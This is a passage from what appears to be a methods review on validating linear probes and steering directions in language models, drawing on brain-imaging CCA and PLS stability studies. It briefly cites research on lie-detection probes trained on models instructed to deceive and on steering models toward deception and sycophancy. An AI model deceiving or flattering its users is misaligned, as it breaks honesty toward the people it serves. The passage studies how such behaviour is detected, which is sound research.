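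For each rival, the researcher then builds a test set in which the rival opposes the target, and checks that it does, as von Klinski's team did by comparing the probabilities of the true and false answers. Reversed test data is more informative than balanced test data because a probe that detects the rival scores close to 0 on it. On balanced data the same probe scores 0.5, as would a probe that detects nothing. Balance is the better choice for training data, because with equal numbers of obedient truths, disobedient truths, obedient falsehoods and disobedient falsehoods, obedience no longer predicts the label. It is worth leaving at least one rival out of the training design and using it only for testing, because success on it gives some idea of how the probe will perform with confounders that nobody has listed.

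The next step is to leave whole data sets out of training, one at a time. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a design of this kind for lie detection. The probe is trained on data from models instructed to deceive and tested on data from other settings, including one in which the model misdescribes itself in a game. Not every model had data for every setting, so comparisons between models need care.

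The layer, penalty and threshold have to be chosen on the training data sets, and the same fitted probe should be used in every test. Jayabahu reports that refitting the probe for each of 14 prompt wordings gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival conversations, whereas one fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 across all the wordings. The score of a probe fitted directly to each left-out set is still useful as a second figure, because it helps distinguish a set that lacks the information from one where the fixed probe's direction is wrong.

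For a claim that a probe works on new kinds of data, the sample size is the number of data sets. By that count, the brain researchers who took their American results to a second cohort of Dutch children gained one observation, however many children took part. Natarajan and colleagues' ten AUROCs averaged 0.689 with a standard deviation of 0.165. If each data set held 1,000 responses, a calculation based on responses would give a 95% margin of about 0.01. The calculation based on data sets is

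0.689 ± 2.26 × 0.165 / √10

or roughly 0.57 to 0.81. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because at least three of the ten data sets come from the same benchmark.

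## Reading meaning into the weights and testing whether the model uses them

Researchers usually want to know what a probe or a CCA has found, as well as whether its score holds up in new data, so they interpret its weights or loadings. Brain researchers name CCA dimensions by their loadings, and people who study language models call a probe's weights a "truth direction". But a score can hold up in new data while the weights behind it change, so claims about the weights need a separate test.

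The simple model from the discussion of sample size shows how far the two can come apart. Suppose two teams fit a difference-of-averages probe for the same property in 4,096-dimensional activations. Each team has its own 1,000 examples, and the class averages are four standard deviations apart. Both probes are right on 92% of new examples. The cosine between their weights is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and its expected value is only about

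g² / (g² + 4D/n) = 16 / (16 + 16.4) = 0.49

The two directions are therefore about 60 degrees apart. Each consists of the true direction plus a random component of about the same length. The random component barely lowers the score, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions hardly overlaps with the one that separates the classes.

### Stable weights can be wrong

Helmer and colleagues simulated repeating an analysis on new people and measured how similar the weights were. With a true correlation of 0.3, the average cosine between the CCA weights from two samples was close to 0 when the samples were small, and approached 1 only as they grew. PLS weights were often similar even in small samples, because they are biased towards the first principal component.

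This bias arises even when the label is random. With one label, the PLS weights are the covariances between the variables and that label. If there is no real relation, these covariances are due to chance, and chance covariances are largest along directions with large variance. Suppose a table has 100 principal components and the variance of the k-th is proportional to 1/k. The first component then accounts for 19% of the expected squared length of the weights, compared with 1% for a direction picked at random. Two laboratories could therefore run PLS on data with no real association and get somewhat similar weights.

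Loadings have the same problem. In the simulations, CCA loadings needed about as many people as CCA weights did to become stable, while PLS loadings were extremely stable even when the sample was so small that the loadings were badly wrong.

This casts doubt on an argument in favour of PLS. In *Influence of sample size and analytic approach on stability and interpretation*, Grady, Rieck and colleagues (2020) mapped where brain activity during a task correlated with accuracy on it, using data sets of 171 and 865 people. PLS maps were more similar across separate subsamples than maps made by testing each point in the brain individually, and the researchers counted this as an advantage. The similarity may be an advantage, but a shared bias towards high-variance directions would also produce it.

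Nobody knows the true weights in real data, so researchers can check only whether the estimated weights are stable. Helmer and colleagues repeatedly drew two non-overlapping groups from each of their two cohorts and compared the weights. In the Human Connectome Project, each group had at most 474 people for 200 variables, and the CCA weights remained unstable even though a permutation test on the whole sample found a significant correlation (p = 0.001). In the UK Biobank, each group had up to 10,000 people, or 50 per variable, the number the simulations had called for, and the weights were almost the same in both groups.

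PLS weights, unlike CCA weights, resembled the first principal component in both cohorts. In the UK Biobank, a real association may lie along that direction, so the resemblance isn't necessarily an error, but the stability of the weights isn't enough to tell.

### A correlation that replicated without its weights

Nakua, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the stability and reproducibility of brain-behavior relationships*, tested scores and weights separately in the American ABCD cohort. They related the thickness of 68 cortical regions to 11 parent-rated scales of behaviour problems in 9,191 children and, in a separate analysis, to seven cognitive tests in 9,034 children. To test the score, they fitted each method on 80% of the children and measured the strength of the association in the rest. To test the weights, which the paper calls loadings, they fitted each method on two random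 halves of the children and correlated the two sets of weights. They repeated both tests 10,000 times and counted a result as replicated if its average was more than 1.96 standard deviations above zero.

For the cognitive tests, both the score and the weights of the first association replicated, with both CCA and PLS. The weights from the two halves typically correlated at 0.6 to 0.8. For behaviour problems, the first CCA association passed the score test, at 2.31 standard deviations, but its weights did not replicate. CCA also gave most weight to social problems and a region of the right temporal lobe, whereas PLS gave most weight to aggression and a region of the right frontal lobe.

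Both analyses had more than 100 children per variable, which would be ample for a true correlation of 0.3, but the association with behaviour problems was much weaker. The noise formula gives a first canonical correlation of about 0.12 for two unrelated tables of this size, and the observed one was 0.13. Bao and colleagues' formula implies a true correlation of roughly 0.08, compared with 0.19 for the cognitive tests. These are approximations, partly because the study used rank correlations. A correlation of 0.08 is detectable in 9,000 children, but the data provide little evidence about which variables produce it.

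### Turning weights into patterns

Even perfectly accurate weights can mislead, because a variable that records only noise may get a large weight, as in the earlier example of scanner noise. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show how to correct for this, using two measurements of the same kind:

x₁ = signal + noise

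x₂ = noise

The best weights are (1, −1), although x₂ carries no signal.

To find out where the signal is, one multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the measurements. Let the signal have variance s and the noise variance d, and assume that they are uncorrelated. The covariance matrix then has s + d and d in its first row, and d and d in its second. The products are

first entry: (s + d) × 1 + d × (−1) = s

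second entry: d × 1 + d × (−1) = 0

The result, (s, 0), points in the direction (1, 0), which correctly shows that only x₁ contains the signal. This is the activation pattern that Sadeghi and Becker computed for their probes.

The misleading weight can even be the larger one. In another example by Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ only in x₁, yet the best classifier gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁. Adding x₂ raises the correlation with the label from 0.83 to 0.92. The weights are right for extracting a signal, as in a device that lets paralysed people communicate, but a surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern.

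Some brain researchers now routinely convert weights to patterns. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, for example, describes computing a pattern in each training fold and averaging the patterns over 40 splits.

The individual dimensions of an activation seldom have a clear meaning, so researchers who use probes rarely ask which single dimension carries the signal. The distinction between a probe's weights and its pattern matters because they compare whole directions, remove them and push activations along them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compares these directions for 150 logistic probes on two models. The median cosine between a probe's pattern and the difference of the class averages was 0.99. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern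 was 0.30 for the Llama model and 0.23 for the Qwen model.

The weights also depended more on the sample than the patterns did. The paper compares five versions of each probe, fitted in cross-validation, and reports the least similar pair. The median cosine similarities for these pairs were 0.82 and 0.84 for the weights, and 0.99 for the patterns. Any two versions shared three quarters of their training data, so weights fitted to separate questions would probably agree less.

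Interpreting patterns instead of weights has a drawback. For a least-squares probe, the pattern is always proportional to the difference between the class averages, so it describes the data rather than the probe. It includes every confounder that differs between the classes, even one whose influence the weights cancel out.

### A stability check for probes

The brain studies suggest a check that takes little extra work:

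1. Divide the units (entities, templates or conversations) at random into two halves with nothing in common, and fit the probe to each half with the same layer, penalty and scaling.
2. Compute the cosine between the two sets of weights, and the cosine between the two patterns.
3. Apply both probes to a third set of examples and correlate their scores within each class. Across both classes together, the scores of any two accurate probes will correlate.
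4. Repeat all of this with shuffled labels to find out how much similarity arises by chance.
5. Fit the probe to a data set built in a different way, and compare its direction and its scores with the original ones.

Shuffling the labels is necessary because the cosine between random directions is too low a baseline. In 4,096 dimensions, that cosine is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. But difference-of-averages probes fitted to random labels lean towards high-variance directions, just as PLS does. If the variance of the k-th component is proportional to 1/k, the typical cosine between two such probes is about 0.14. A strong penalty on a logistic probe has a similar effect, because it moves the weights towards the difference of averages. Increasing the penalty may therefore make the weights more stable without making them more accurate.

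If the scores replicate but the weights do not, the probe may still be a good detector, but there is no basis for interpreting its direction. Agreement between the halves does not rule out a confounder, because both halves contain the same confounders. Comparing data sets built in different ways helps, but the cosine can be modest even when they share a real signal. Suppose the patterns in two data sets share a contribution from the same property, and each data set adds its own confounder. If all three contributions are equally long and at right angles to each other, the cosine between the two patterns is 0.5.

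### Information that the task did not need

A network may not use a direction even if that direction is stable and well understood. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) tested whether a probe can find a property that was useless to the network in training. As Belinkov describes it, they changed the training data so that the property had the same value in every example. The property therefore could not help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the networks' activations.

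The likely explanation is that the layers pass on much of their input whether or not anything later depends on it, as they do in untrained networks. The experiment cannot show whether a network trained on ordinary data uses the property, because the property may be useful to such a network.

### Removing a property

Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests whether a model uses a property by deleting that property from its activations. The researcher fits a linear probe, projects its direction out of the activations, and repeats the process on what remains. The model then computes its predictions from the altered activations. If the predictions change, that is evidence that the model was using the property.

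The two-measurement example shows why one round isn't enough. Projecting out the weights (1, −1) leaves the sum x₁ + x₂, which is the signal plus twice the noise, so a second probe can still find some signal. Projecting out the pattern (1, 0) leaves only x₂, which contains none. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) makes the general point that removing the weights removes only what one detector reads, while removing the pattern removes the linear information itself. Either removal can also delete other information, such as the copy of the noise in x₁ that is lost when the pattern is projected out, which the network might have been using for something else.

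A removal can therefore be incomplete, or it can damage other properties. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both problems in BERT. The model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door". The interventions were meant to change the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") without changing that of the noun just before the verb ("keys").

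The probe that guides an intervention is a poor measure of its success, because the intervention is designed to change that probe's output. Canby and colleagues therefore used 40% of their sentences to fit the probes for intervening, another 40% to fit separate validation probes, and the rest for testing. They made the two properties independent in the validation data so that a probe for one could not rely on the other.

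Completeness measures how close the validation probe's output for the subject comes to the intended output, and selectivity measures how little the output for the other noun changes. Both run from 0 to 1, and reliability is their harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S). The table gives the results for BERT's final layer, with each method's strength set to maximise reliability.

| Method | What it does to the activation | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
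|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves it to the other side of linear probes' boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Shifts it to change the output of a small neural probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Projects out one linear probe after another | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Projects out a subspace chosen to defeat linear probes | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The first two methods, which try to turn "singular" into "plural", scored higher on reliability in every layer than the last two, which try to delete the distinction. The neural-probe methods did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in the last three. BERT originally chose the right verb form in 98.6% of cases, but applying AlterRep to the final layer made it choose the wrong one almost every time.

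The comparison is probably unfair to the deletion methods. A deletion counts as complete only if the validation probe then gives both answers a probability of 50% on every sentence. If the probe were instead confidently right on half of the sentences and confidently wrong on the other half, its answers would carry no information about the subject, but completeness would be close to 0. Canby and colleagues suspect a related problem, that the validation probes were never trained on "neutral" activations and that no English sentence would produce one. The study also covers only one model and one grammatical task.

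### Pushing along a direction

The most common intervention in larger language models is steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. In a study of safety-relevant behaviours, Bajwa and Poesio used the same directions to detect a behaviour and to steer the model. They measured the effect of steering in two ways. In the first, the model read a transcript and answered yes or no to whether the transcript showed the behaviour. An effect of 0 means steering changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it made the model answer as it normally would for a transcript that does show the behaviour. In the second, the model wrote its own reply under steering, and another language model rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the reply showed the behaviour.

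On deception transcripts built like the training data, a push of twice the standard size had an effect of 1.53 along the difference of averages and 0.13 along the logistic weights. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best steering directions lie closer to the difference of averages than the best probing directions do. Part of the gap may come from how Bajwa and Poesio scaled each push, which was to match the distance between the class averages as measured along the push's own direction. That distance is shorter for a direction at a large angle to the difference of averages, so the push is smaller.

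The size of the effect depended heavily on the data. On two other sets of deception examples, the same push along the difference of averages had effects of only 0.05 and 0.35. For awareness of high stakes, the effect was still large on new conversations, at 1.34.

Steering also affected the model's judgements and its behaviour differently. Steering for deception barely changed the ratings of the model's own replies on the new data. Steering for high stakes had a large effect on the model's answers about new conversations, but raised the rating of its own replies there only from 1.67 to 2.38. At one strength, steering for sycophancy raised the rating on maths questions from about 1 to 9.42 but moved the yes-or-no measure in the wrong direction. A single spike like this is weak evidence, because the replies also became much less coherent and each rating is an average of only 24 replies.

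*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* reports a much stronger effect. For each question, the researchers copied activations from the model's written reasoning into a run without reasoning, and sorted them by whether this produced the correct answer. They built a direction by subtracting half of the average failed activation from the average successful one. They then rotated the last activation of the prompt that asks for an immediate answer onto this direction. Average accuracy over 25 tasks rose from 46% to 85% on the Llama model and from 52% to 86% on the Qwen model, higher than with written reasoning.

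However, each direction came from activations that the researchers had sorted using the correct answer to the same question, so it may partly encode that answer. Steering with the average direction across all questions in a task gave accuracies of 46% and 50%, no better than without steering. Yet probes fitted to the same labels had average AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.80 on held-out questions, so the successful activations in a task do have something in common that a probe can detect.

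### Held-out inputs and random directions

An intervention can overfit, much as a probe can. The researcher picks a layer, a strength and a direction, and the combination with the largest effect on one set of prompts will usually have a smaller effect on others. Researchers should make these choices on the training data and include some test prompts that were built differently. Bajwa and Poesio chose their steering layers on training data and tested on new sets, which is how they found the weaker effects on deception.

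Steering experiments also need a control for the push itself, because a large enough push in any direction will disturb a network. On one of Bajwa and Poesio's deception sets, pushing towards deception made the model more likely to call honest transcripts deceptive, but an equally strong push in the opposite direction did too, with an effect of 0.12. A general disturbance could produce this result. Their main comparisons do not include random directions, which would have shown how large an effect to expect from disturbance alone.

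The simplest control is to repeat the intervention with many random directions of the same length and calculate a p-value as for random networks. If the intervention removes dimensions, the control should remove the same number of random dimensions.

Completely random directions are too easy to beat, however. In 4,096 dimensions, only 2.4% of a random direction's squared length lies, on average, in the 100 components with the most variance, and a push along those components may well have the largest effect. A better control is a difference-of-averages direction fitted to shuffled labels and scaled to the same length as the real direction. If the variance of the k-th component is proportional to 1/k, about 58% of this control's expected squared length lies in those 100 components. Like the real direction, it is weighted towards high-variance components, but it has no connection to the property.

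If an intervention has no more effect than these controls, the network may still use the property. It may hold a second copy elsewhere, or the intervention may have come after the layers that use the information. Testing several layers and positions reduces the risk of missing a real effect, but each extra test is another chance to find an effect by luck, so the controls have to go through the same search.
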